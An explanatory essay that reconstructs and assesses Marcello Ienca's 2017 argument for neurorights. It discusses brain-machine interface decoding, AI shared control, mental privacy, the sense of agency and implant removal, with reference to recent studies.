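# Marcello Ienca on Brain-Machine Interfaces, Artificial Intelligence and Neurorights

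## The article, the technology it discusses and its argument

*Brain Machine Interfaces, Artificial Intelligence and Neurorights* (2017) is a short article by the ethicist Marcello Ienca. It appeared on 18 December 2017 in the newsletter of IEEE Brain, the neurotechnology programme of the engineering association IEEE. Neurotechnology covers any device or method that records or alters the activity of the brain, and neurorights are moral or legal rights that protect a person's brain and mind. Ienca argues that artificial intelligence makes brain recordings more revealing, and that it can blur the line between what a user does and what a machine does on the user's behalf. He presents four rights in response:

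- **Mental privacy**: protection against others who collect or infer one's mental information without consent.
- **Psychological continuity**: protection of one's identity and the coherence of one's mental life against alteration by others without consent, whether or not it does harm.
- **Mental integrity**: protection against unauthorised and harmful manipulation of one's neural activity.
- **Cognitive liberty**: the freedom to decide whether to use neurotechnology on oneself, and to refuse its coercive use.

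Ienca was then a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich. He has been professor for Ethics of AI and Neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich since 2023, according to his university profile page.

### How a brain-machine interface works

A brain-machine interface turns brain signals into commands for a device, and sometimes sends signals back to the brain. Many engineers and doctors call it a "brain-computer interface". It works in four stages (measurement, decoding, output and feedback), which repeat several times a second when a paralysed person uses it to move a cursor on a screen.

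A brain-machine interface first has to measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses sensors in a cap to pick up the brain's electrical activity through the skull. It needs no surgery, but the signal is weak and noisy. Surgically implanted electrodes can record individual nerve cells. When a person imagines moving a hand to the right, the cells near the electrodes fire in a pattern that differs, on average, from the pattern for moving it to the left.

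The decoder is the program that infers the intended movement from that pattern, and today it is usually a machine-learning model. During calibration, the screen shows a series of targets, the person tries to move towards each one, and the software records the brain activity together with the target's direction. From many such pairs, the model learns how activity relates to direction. It then uses this relation to infer where the person wants the cursor to go when no target is shown. The output is the cursor's movement. Seeing that movement gives the person feedback, so if the cursor drifts too high, they aim lower on the next attempt.

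The same chain can also control a car. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a man in California, paralysed in all four limbs, who steered a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan by imagining movements of his right thumb. A neural network extracted features from his brain signals, a simpler linear decoder turned these into a cursor position, and the cursor set the car's steering and speed. A camera on the car sent him video. The researchers capped the speed at 4 miles per hour and kept other traffic off the course.

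Speech is harder to decode and relies more on machine learning. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that had paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaging 56 words per minute. Of 183,060 sentences, the decoder got 53.3% exactly right;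 he corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct.

The language model in that chain favours word sequences that are common in English, so a mistake can still come out as a fluent sentence. For example, the man rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". A reader who did not know what he had meant to say could not spot the error, but he can, and in this system he makes the final decision on the output.

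Machine learning can also enter at a second point, after decoding. In shared control, an AI component completes or corrects what the user's brain signals command. For a cursor, the simplest version is a weighted average of two velocities:

$$v = (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,v_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $v_{\text{user}}$ is the velocity the decoder infers from the brain, $v_{\text{AI}}$ is the velocity that would carry the cursor to the target the software rates as most probable, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. The person steers alone at $\alpha = 0$, and the software steers alone at $\alpha = 1$. When the two velocities point the same way, the cursor moves in that direction whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a successful movement is weak evidence of how much the person contributed to it.

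Engineers add such help because it works, especially when the brain signal is poor. The UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports a test with four people wearing EEG caps, one of them paralysed from the waist down. A camera-based AI system inferred what each person was trying to do and helped to guide a cursor or a robotic arm. All four finished faster with the help. The paralysed participant moved four blocks with the arm in about six and a half minutes, and could not complete the task without the AI. That result is hard to dismiss, even though the sample is small. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that in the cursor task the rate of hitting targets rose 2.1-fold in the participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold in the paralysed one. The survey *Human-Centered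 Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) finds that direct control takes a lot of mental effort, but that badly calibrated assistance frustrates users with erratic or wrong corrections.

At the far end of the range, the person supplies a goal and the machine produces the whole movement. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) read a brief brain signal once, at the start, and left the rest to an AI policy working from camera images. They tested the idea with recordings from monkeys and a simulated robot arm, so no animal or person was actually in control. Each scene held three cubes, any of which could be the target, so the policy had a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly from the images alone. The brain signal determined the choice, and when the researchers swapped in a recording made for a different goal, the robot's behaviour changed to match.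 With the richest version of the signal, the robot completed the intended grasp in 81% of 132 new scenes.

Some devices also send signals into the brain. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) gives the example of adaptive deep brain stimulation, which tracks neural markers of a movement disorder and uses an algorithm to adjust the stimulation in response. This algorithm acts directly on the user's brain, unlike one that decodes brain signals only to move a cursor on a screen.

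### Where the word "neuroright" came from

The idea of a legal right over one's own mind is older than the term "neurorights". In the early 2000s, Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia argued, without using the term, that cognitive liberty should count as a fundamental right. As Ienca (2021) recounts in *On Neurorights*, a longer and separate work, Boire developed the idea in response to debates about brain imaging and mind reading, and Sententia in response to debates about cognitive enhancement.

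Ienca dates the term "neurorights" to April 2017, when he and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno published a paper and a short companion post. The post, BioMed Central's *A new category of human rights*, uses the word for the rights they were proposing, but the claim that they were first deserves a little caution because it is Ienca's own. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017), the paper, compared trends in neurotechnology with the main human rights instruments. It concluded that existing rights "may not be sufficient" and proposed the four rights that Ienca's December article repeats.

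The word "neurorights" reached a much larger audience on 8 November 2017, when *Nature* published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, a comment by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and their co-authors in the Morningside Group. The group's neuroscientists, engineers, clinicians and ethicists had met at Columbia University that May. The comment opens with an invented case in which a paralysed man, annoyed with his research team, controls a robotic hand through a brain-machine interface. The hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. The man apologises for a malfunction, but wonders whether his annoyance had something to do with it. Yuste, Goering and their colleagues worry that "auto-complete" or "auto-correct" functions in such devices could leave people struggling to claim their behaviour as their own. They call for clauses on neurorights in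 international treaties, and for a new convention to define prohibited uses of neurotechnology and machine intelligence.

The two lists are easy to confuse because each has four entries. Ienca and Andorno list rights, while the *Nature* article lists areas of concern, and the entries only partly correspond.

| Rights in Ienca and Andorno | Areas of concern in Yuste and colleagues | Fit |
|---|---|---|
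| Mental privacy | Privacy and consent | Close |
| Psychological continuity, mental integrity | Agency and identity | Partial |
| Cognitive liberty | Augmentation | Same subject, different emphasis |
| No counterpart | Bias | None |

The two groups agree most clearly on mental privacy. Both want people to be able to keep their neural data, meaning recordings of activity in the nervous system, from others. They differ on enhancement. Ienca's December article would leave competent adults free to enhance themselves as long as they respect the liberties of others, whereas Yuste and colleagues want national and international limits on which augmenting devices people may use. None of the four rights covers bias in algorithms, although Ienca does ask for fair access to the technology. Perseus Strategies (2022) later credited the Morningside Group with identifying five neurorights in 2017, but the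 *Nature* comment contains no such list.

### The argument in five premises

Ienca writes in continuous prose and does not number his steps. The following version is a reconstruction, and its fifth premise carries the recommendation.

1. Brain recordings carry private information that people cannot fully control.
2. Machine learning makes this information easier to extract.
3. When an AI component takes part in controlling a device, it becomes harder to tell who acted.
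4. Existing rights may not be specific enough to deal with these problems.
5. The law should therefore recognise four rights: mental privacy, psychological continuity, mental integrity and cognitive liberty.

Ienca supports the first premise by pointing out that recordings can hold clues to a person's health and mental states, and that people have little voluntary control over their brain signals. The second is his forecast that decoding will become easier as sensors, spatial resolution and machine learning improve together, so even here machine learning is one of several causes. He takes the third from a 2013 paper by Haselager and presents it as a hypothesis with "preliminary empirical corroboration" from one early trial. He bases the fourth on the comparison of human rights instruments that he and Andorno had made in April.

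Only the second and third premises concern AI. The first would hold without machine learning, since a neurologist can see signs of epilepsy in an EEG trace by eye. The fourth is a claim about law, and the fifth is the conclusion. A case for neurorights would remain without AI, because the April paper had already derived the same four rights from brain imaging, lie detection, neuromarketing and brain stimulation. The second premise supports mental privacy, and the third supports psychological continuity, which Ienca says might guide "the responsible integration of AI" in the control of these devices. He gives no AI-specific reason for mental integrity or cognitive liberty, and what he says about both would apply equally to a crude stimulator with little or no software.

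Readers could easily overestimate how much independent support the argument has. Ienca cites his own paper with Andorno four times, always in the third person: "scholars have argued", "ethicists and lawyers have recently proposed", "a recent comparative analysis". Only the reference list shows that he is one of the scholars, though he does write "as I stated elsewhere" about a different piece of his, in *Scientific American*. The first, fourth and fifth premises all rely on the paper with Andorno. He adds that leading neuroscientists have recently "endorsed" the proposal, citing the *Nature* comment, but this overstates their support. Yuste, Goering and colleagues do call for neurorights, but the April paper is not among their twelve references and their concerns only partly match its rights. The two groups seem instead to have reached a similar idea within months of each other, which is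 still some evidence that the worry was a natural one in 2017.

The article is more cautious than a list of its premises suggests. Ienca writes that existing safeguards "might be insufficient". He leaves open whether neurorights would be new legal provisions or evolutionary interpretations, which extend existing rights to cover a new threat. If reinterpretation is enough, premise 4 can be true and the law may still need no new rights. He also leaves open whether such rights belong to the brain or the whole person, and whether parents may enhance their children. He grants that an interface that includes AI can, as a whole, "massively augment" what a user can do, especially a user with severe motor impairment. The UCLA participant who could move the blocks only with the AI's help is a later example. He also warns against "fear-mongering narratives" that could delay research and deprive patients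 of the benefits of these devices.

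## What AI can read from the brain, and the right to mental privacy

### Why brain data might need special protection

In his article, Ienca names three ways a brain-machine interface can expose a user's private information, but he gives no examples. Incidental disclosure happens when a device reveals something private during normal use, as a speech decoder would if it printed a sentence the user was only thinking. Unintended leakage happens when data reach people who should not have them, for instance because the app for a consumer EEG headset copies its recordings to a badly secured server. Malicious theft happens when someone deliberately attacks such a server to take the data. As Ienca and Andorno note, research recordings are usually stored in outside databases and headset recordings are often stored in the cloud, so a thief can take them without touching the device or the person.

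Bank records and medical files can also be leaked or stolen, so that risk alone doesn't explain why brain data would need a right of their own. Ienca and Andorno start from what they call the "inception problem". Traditional privacy rules protect information that exists outside a person, such as a letter or a phone number, but neural data are harder to separate from the brain activity that produces them. They conclude that protection has to cover the activity itself, before anyone records it.

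Ienca and Andorno also worry that someone could record brain signals without the person's awareness, which would make consent impossible. This is their least convincing reason, since few people would fail to notice an EEG cap or a scanner. More plausibly, people would know they were wearing a sensor but not what its data could reveal. In one experiment they describe, researchers recorded the brain signals of 45 volunteers as they read 75 acronyms, such as "FBI" and "DVD". A computer could identify each volunteer from these signals with 94% accuracy. Someone who had agreed only to a reading test would also have provided data that could be used to identify them.

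Their remaining reason concerns control. People normally protect their privacy by choosing what to leave unsaid. A brain recording can capture activity before they make that choice, including activity they are not conscious of, so they cannot filter it in the same way. This is the strongest of the three reasons, and the decoding experiments below are directly relevant to it.

### Could a court order a brain scan?

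Ienca and Andorno are unsure whether mental privacy should be absolute. Human rights law allows no exceptions to a few rights, such as freedom from torture, but allows limited exceptions to most others, including privacy. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe wanted an absolute rule that nobody may probe a person's mind against their will, even with a court order. Ienca and Andorno see good initial reasons to let courts order brain scans of people reasonably suspected of a serious crime, because many countries already let the authorities compel genetic tests of suspects, and a brain scan is painless and requires no surgery.

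It is unsettled whether the right against self-incrimination covers brain data. In US law, the state may force a suspect to provide physical evidence, such as blood, but not to testify. A scan that showed whether a suspect remembered a murder weapon would be hard to classify, because police would obtain it like a blood sample but learn from it the kind of thing they would learn from a confession. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the evidence exists independently of the suspect's will, and one reading of its cases is that the rule protects people from having to cooperate actively. Ienca and Andorno leave the question open for public debate, but warn that if courts accept recorded thoughts as evidence, prosecutors could take answers from the brains of suspects who still formally had a right to silence. If cooperation is the test, the answer depends partly on the technology, because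 a court cannot simply use force to operate a decoder that needs a willing subject.

Ienca's later work makes it harder to hold that the right to mental privacy is relative. In 2021, he argued that people need to be able to conceal their thoughts to exercise freedom of thought fully. The UN Human Rights Committee treats freedom of thought as a right without exceptions. If that freedom requires mental privacy, a court that orders a brain scan may be limiting freedom of thought without the power to do so.

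### What decoders can do now

People who already have brain implants offer the most direct test of whether a decoder can pick up private thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech loss from ALS or a stroke, all of whom had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences that the researchers showed them. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With 125,000 words, which the researchers tested with two participants, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

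In the recordings, inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech, so a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance. The experiment demonstrated incidental disclosure, although the participants were imagining sentences on request.

The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions, a task that many people solve by silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The researchers could decode the directions from her brain activity while she waited to move. When she had only one arrow to remember, or had to copy a line drawing instead, they could not decode the directions better than chance. That suggests the signal came from silent words rather than from planning the hand movement.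 In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

Kunz and colleagues could not, however, decode complete, intelligible sentences from open-ended thought. The decoder produced more words when participants were asked to think about something like a favourite film quote than when they were asked to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish.

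They also tested two safeguards. For devices that decode attempted speech, they labelled examples of inner speech as silence in the training data, and the model learned to ignore inner speech. This worked on stored recordings, but they have not yet shown that it works in live use. For devices that decode inner speech, they added a keyword that the user must silently say before the system produces any text. In live tests with one participant, the system handled the keyword correctly 98.75% of the time.

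These results weaken the claim that people cannot filter what a brain-machine interface discloses, because engineers can build a filter for them. But the keyword only controls the output. The software has to monitor brain activity constantly to detect the keyword, so a company could still store the recordings, and a thief could still steal them.

Private thought includes more than inner speech. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tried to describe what people were seeing or remembering, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Six people spent about 17 hours each in the experiments, mostly watching short silent videos. A language model converted written captions of the videos into sets of numbers that represent their meaning, and a decoder learned to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, the software started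 with a meaningless placeholder and replaced or added words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions that best matched the decoded numbers.

The descriptions were accurate enough to pick out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When participants recalled videos with their eyes closed, accuracy for the best of them reached nearly 40%. The method still worked when Horikawa excluded the brain's language areas, so it does not seem to depend on people putting the scene into words. That is impressive, and more troubling for privacy than a speech decoder that a user can lock. But the setting was very controlled. Participants had practised matching each of the 72 videos to a written description, and they read that description just before recalling the video. Horikawa presents the output as an interpretation shaped by the language model and the training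 captions, not a literal copy of a thought.

AI can also make a decoder look better than it is. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) reviewed attempts to reconstruct images that people imagine. Five decoders were between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points less accurate for imagined pictures than for seen ones. Researchers had scored reconstructions against a real image only when the person had seen that picture before, so there was no comparable test for invented scenes. An image generator can produce a realistic picture even when the brain signal contributes very little. Researchers have obtained convincing "reconstructions" from randomised brain data by generating many images and choosing the best. A false but persuasive picture could harm the person scanned as much as a correct one.

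Meta's Brain2Qwerty produced the strongest 2026 result without surgery. It reconstructs sentences from the brain's magnetic fields, recorded by magnetoencephalography (MEG) as people type. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the second version, tested on nine healthy volunteers, got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% wrong for the best participant. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether Brain2Qwerty was relying on typing rhythm instead of the content of the brain signal, by replacing the brain recordings with synthetic signals that kept the same time structure. Character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to chance, so the model depends on real brain activity.

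That is still some way from reading thoughts. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that the system needs a room-sized scanner and learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a brain-decoding contest, says there is no clear path from typing-based systems to ones that would work for patients who cannot move their fingers. It adds that decoding speech without surgery has only begun to beat chance by a significant margin.

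Consumer headsets are further behind because most of them use EEG. Frontier's *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026) summarises the test of Brain2Qwerty's first version on 35 volunteers, in which the model got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG. Ienca was right to forecast that sensors and machine learning would have to improve together, because better software cannot fully make up for a weak signal.

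However, better software can also improve decoding by itself. In *MEG2text*, Yang and Duan (2026) ranked the words that a brain recording might correspond to, and the correct word was among the top ten about 64% of the time, almost 17 percentage points more often than with an earlier system. Part of the gain came from fixing errors in the implementation. But accuracy still improved when they kept the features extracted from the brain signal identical and changed only the rule for choosing a word. This is good evidence for Ienca's second premise, that machine learning makes private information easier to extract. It also creates a problem for consent, because a recording that reveals little today may reveal more when analyzed with later software, and the person who agreed to it cannot know how much.

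The most accurate systems decode what someone is trying to express. Smithsonian magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts* describes a 2026 study in which a participant with ALS typed 22 words per minute with 95% accuracy by attempting finger movements. Accuracy falls when people imagine speaking, and falls much further when their thoughts wander. Kunz's and Horikawa's decoders also had to be trained on data from the person they were meant to read, which took time and cooperation. Horikawa expects that methods for matching one brain to another could reduce this requirement, so relying on it for permanent protection would be unwise.

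Whether these studies count as mind-reading depends on the definition. The counting experiment qualifies if the term covers any unspoken mental content, but none of these studies extracted a stream of thought from an unwilling person. Ienca's first two premises require only the weaker claim that some unspoken mental content can be decoded, and that claim now looks secure.

### The same inference without a brain signal

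A harder objection is that, even if AI can infer mental states, it may not matter whether the data come from the brain. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version, the score comes from a wearable device that measures brain signals. In the other, an AI system infers it from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. If the score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both versions, it is hard to see why the applicant should have special protection only in the first. The same could be said of a score based on eye movements or tone of voice.

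In 2017, Ienca and Andorno acknowledged that interrogators and polygraphs had threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners. But they argued that such methods work only through proxies, such as speech or pulse, and are often too inaccurate to support conclusions about the mind. On this view, neurotechnology differs from older methods in degree. The argument was reasonable then, but it depends on proxies remaining inaccurate, and AI is improving them as well as brain reading.

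Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality traits from up to 200 of a person's old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Another study used data that smartphones collect in the background to predict changes in the severity of a person's depression. Neither method gives an employer a reliable view of someone's mind, but neither requires a scanner, and the posts may already be online.

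The objection is therefore stronger for information about mood, personality and health, which leave traces in many kinds of data. A rule that protects only brain signals would be easy to avoid, because the same information could be taken from other sources. An unspoken sentence usually leaves no such trace, so a brain recording can reveal something that a phone cannot. Ienca and Andorno's case for special treatment is strongest for this kind of information, which is also the hardest to obtain at present.

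Ienca's position has moved towards the objection. The definition of the right in the 2017 paper mentions only brain information recorded by a neurodevice. By 2021, Ienca was describing a right that covers mental information inferred from either neural data or "proxy data". He attributed this broader version to the 2017 paper, despite the narrower definition there. He also distinguished mental privacy, which protects mental information however others obtain it, from "neuroprivacy", which protects neural data. In *Beyond neural data*, a 2024 paper in *Neuron*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany extended protection to "cognitive biometrics", a category that includes neural data and other bodily measurements, such as eye movements or heart rate, when used to infer mental states.

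The broader definition closes an obvious loophole, but not all of the original reasons apply to every source it covers. People cannot easily filter their pulse or eye movements, and a phone can record behaviour far more discreetly than an EEG headset can record a brain. But the author of a social media post chose to publish it, even if they did not expect a machine to infer depression from it, and the inception problem hardly applies to a post. So a right that covers all these sources has to rest mainly on the harm of unwanted inference, and much less on the special status of the brain.

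Horiuchi goes further in that direction by proposing a rule for regulators instead of a new human right. The rule would apply whenever technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mental state or characteristics, whatever data it used. UNESCO gives this approach some support in its non-binding 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, where it asks states to apply the same ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. The duties under Horiuchi's rule depend on how someone obtains and uses the inference. The employer's score would fall into the strictest of three levels because it affects a hiring decision, so the employer would need independent review and a way for the applicant to contest the result. If the employer had concealed the inference and it concerned something as sensitive as mental health, the practice would be presumptively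 prohibited. The source of the data can still add duties, for example when a device requires surgery or also acts on the brain.

This approach handles inaccurate inferences better than Ienca's does. A right to keep mental information private suits true secrets, but a false label of instability can just as easily lead to someone losing a job. Horiuchi's rule covers both true and false inferences, and it avoids the term "mental data" because that term can make a machine's guess sound like a fact. However, the proposed levels have not been empirically validated, and the rule excludes raw physiological measurements that nobody has yet interpreted as evidence of a mental state. A company that only stored EEG recordings could therefore fall outside the rule. Better software can extract more from an old recording, so there is still good reason to protect neural data from the moment of collection.

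More recently, Ienca has also placed the danger in the wider market for personal data. In a *Nature* feature published on 19 November 2025, he compared adding neural data to "giving steroids to the existing data economy". On this view, a company could profit from a headset without decoding anyone's thoughts. Even a crude signal of attention or mood could be valuable if the company combined it with the browsing history, purchases and location data it already holds.

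## Who is acting when AI shares control, and the rights meant to protect the self

### "Did I do that?"

Ienca's third premise, that AI assistance makes it harder to tell who acted, comes from a 2013 paper by Pim Haselager of Radboud University. Suppose someone steers a wheelchair by imagining movements, and the software takes over without telling the user because the chair is about to hit a door frame. The chair passes through the door, and the user wonders, "Did I do that?" Haselager thought users might not know, whether the movement succeeded or failed.

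The question of who is acting involves three things that can vary independently. The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who performs an action. Causal control is how far the person's brain signals determine what the device does; in the cursor formula, it shrinks as $\alpha$ rises. Responsibility is whether other people may fairly blame the person for the result. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose implant improves her movement but feels alien to her, which weakens her sense of agency.

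People can also feel agency that they do not have. In the bachelor's thesis *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications*, van Acken (2012) told participants that they could control a virtual hand by imagining its movements. The hand followed a fixed program, so any sense of agency they reported was an illusion. In *BCI and a user's judgment of agency*, Vlek, van Acken and colleagues (2014) warn of this illusion of control and of automatism, in which people act without feeling that they are acting.

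In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans and colleagues studied people who really were in control. They first checked that participants could use a brain-machine interface reasonably well, then introduced mismatches between the decoded brain activity and what participants saw, which weakened the sense of agency. But according to *Progressive Training for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the sense of agency did not fall when the false feedback corrected a movement that the person had controlled badly. Evans and colleagues suggest that users judge their control by what they see because they have no other feedback, such as the feeling of a moving arm.

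If that result carries over to AI assistance, users may feel fully in charge when a good copilot sends the cursor where they wanted it to go, even if the software does most of the steering. It would then be hard to tell who acted, as Ienca says, but the loss of the sense of agency that he fears would be less likely. That loss would be more likely with a bad copilot, whose corrections the user can see are wrong.

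How a person gives the command also seems to matter. In *Agency and responsibility over virtual movements* (Nierula et al., 2019), healthy volunteers moved a virtual arm either by imagining the movement or through their brain's response to a visual signal. Their sense of agency was stronger when they imagined moving, even though the intention and the resulting movement were the same. Using a system that needs only a choice of target, and leaves the whole movement to a robot, might therefore feel less like acting.

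### What users have reported

Ienca supports this premise with one trial. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 people in Australia who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm learned the patterns that preceded each patient's seizures, and a hand-held device warned the patient when one was likely, so that they could take medication or find a safe place. Five interviews were in person and averaged about an hour, and the sixth was by email.

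Four of the six patients gained confidence or felt more in control. Patient 6 could bathe and bake safely, and said of the implant, "it became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings. The "loss of control" that Ienca mentions refers to Patient 3. Her device was "always beeping and always red", she felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed. She had been depressed before, and had coped with her epilepsy by pretending it did not exist.

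This is poor evidence for the third premise. The implant only gave warnings, so no patient had to work out whether a movement was theirs or the software's. Patient 3's distress seems to have come from constant reminders of her illness, and a much simpler alarm might have caused the same distress. Gilbert and colleagues say that their findings do not generalise to a larger population and that the cause of such changes is hard to isolate.

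Gilbert's slides, *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, contain a better example. One user's device sometimes moved without a command because the decoder had wrongly detected one. The user found this jarring, and would ask, "Did the computer mess something up?", or wonder whether the mistake was their own. That is almost exactly Haselager's question, although a decoding error caused the movement, not an AI copilot. Gilbert also quotes a user who said movements felt more natural with practice, so some of the strangeness may fade.

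In a 2022 study by Aflalo and colleagues, a participant used an implant to play an on-screen piano and felt that the piano was playing itself. The electrodes were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements. Activity there rose hundreds of milliseconds before participants reported an urge to move, so a decoder could respond before the person was aware of intending anything. The participant's own brain activity still produced the notes, so causal control was largely intact, but the sense of agency was missing. The researchers found that a suitable algorithm could realign the device's movements with the person's awareness, which suggests that designers can fix at least part of the problem.

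The UCLA trial of 2025 comes closest to the situation Ienca describes, because an AI copilot shared control with the user. UCLA's account includes speed and success but no measure of the sense of agency. A direct test would vary $\alpha$ without telling participants and ask them after each movement how much they felt they had caused it. This experiment would not be especially difficult with EEG caps.

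Samples this small can show that an experience or a benefit is possible, but not how common it is. With one distressed patient out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 64%, and even that assumes the six were typical of future users. The UCLA result is more reliable in one respect, because each participant was compared with themselves and one went from failing the task to completing it. But it provides little evidence about what months of daily use would feel like.

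### Who is to blame for a mistake

The legal scholar Dov Greenbaum argues that predictive software can make cause and effect unclear, particularly if it takes over a device when the brain signal is too noisy. Courts need to establish cause before they can assign criminal guilt. *Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues, in contrast, that we can assign moral blame without first finding out whether the interface decoded the user's intention correctly. It holds that the interface should count as an ordinary, though complicated, tool when we assign such blame.

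The tool view works well for cases of carelessness. Someone who knows that a robotic hand is erratic and uses it right next to another person may be at fault whichever component made the hand close. The view is less helpful in the *Nature* comment's invented case of an annoyed man whose robotic hand hurts an assistant. He is to blame if he decided to hurt the assistant, but if the decoder turned mere annoyance into a squeeze, he made no decision he could be blamed for, and a record of what the decoder detected may not show which happened.

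With shared control, though, outsiders may have better evidence than the user about who acted. Engineers can store $v_{\text{user}}$ and $v_{\text{AI}}$ separately and check later how much each contributed to a movement. This record is imperfect because $v_{\text{user}}$ is itself the decoder's estimate, but it would often be enough to show whether the copilot overrode the user, even when the user cannot tell by introspection.

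### Mental integrity and psychological continuity

Ienca and Andorno hold that an action threatens mental integrity only if it involves direct access to and manipulation of neural signalling, takes place without the person's informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm.

The right to psychological continuity protects the neural functioning that underlies a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices. Ienca and Andorno argue that "unconsented modification by third parties" can violate this right even without causing harm. They describe an experiment in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to suppress activity in part of the frontal cortex, after which participants responded more positively to criticism of their country. Doing this to someone secretly could violate the right even if the person felt fine.

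Ienca and Andorno also apply the right to advertisers who flash images too briefly for conscious perception. This example is less convincing, because a slight preference for one brand over another hardly threatens a person's identity. If every covert influence on a preference counts, the right covers much of marketing. They do not say how large a change must be to violate the right.

In a 2018 paper, Andrea Lavazza defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states and brain data, so that nobody can read, spread or alter them without consent in order to condition that person. Unlike Ienca and Andorno's definition, this one does not require harm, and it includes reading as well as altering. It therefore covers much of what they divide between mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. It is simpler, but it would give a court less guidance on how a stolen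 recording differs from a forced change of mood.

The clearest case for either the right to mental integrity or the right to psychological continuity is "brainjacking", security researchers' term for an attacker changing the settings of someone's implant. Settings can matter a great deal. Gilbert's slides include a 1999 report on a patient with Parkinson's disease who began to cry and said she no longer wished to live when doctors stimulated her brain through one electrode contact. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the stimulation stopped. An attacker who deliberately caused such a depression would violate both rights. If the attacker made her slightly more cheerful instead, there might be no harm, and only the right to psychological continuity would apply. Ienca and Andorno apply this distinction unevenly, because they list causing pain, which is surely a harm, among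 the attacks that might leave mental integrity untouched.

Neither definition covers patients who gave informed consent. In one study that Ienca and Andorno cite, more than half of the patients with deep brain stimulation described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and one said, "I feel like a robot". Ienca and Andorno want the right to mental integrity to protect such patients from harm that is out of proportion to the benefit, yet they accept that doctors always obtain consent for the procedure. This conflicts with their second condition, which requires that consent be absent. The best way to resolve the conflict is to ask what the patient agreed to. Someone who accepted a risk of infection has not thereby accepted a risk of becoming impulsive or apathetic that nobody mentioned.

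### Losing an implant

NeuroVista, the company that made the implant used in the epilepsy trial, essentially ran out of money in 2013, and doctors advised participants to have their devices removed. Rita Leggett, who had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three, tried to keep hers. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by jmason.ie (2024). Gilbert, Ienca and Cook describe her case in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), based on interviews over six years. With the implant, she felt more able to act and more like the same person over time. After its removal, she reported lasting trauma. The paper calls her case "potential evidence" that her rights had been infringed.

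It is not obvious that anyone forced the woman to have her brain implant removed. The Miami Herald uses the word "forced" in its headline for *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, call the removal "non-voluntary" and point to a gap in the rules on what researchers owe participants after a trial. A person can follow medical advice because the company has left no workable alternative, which differs from both free choice and physical force.

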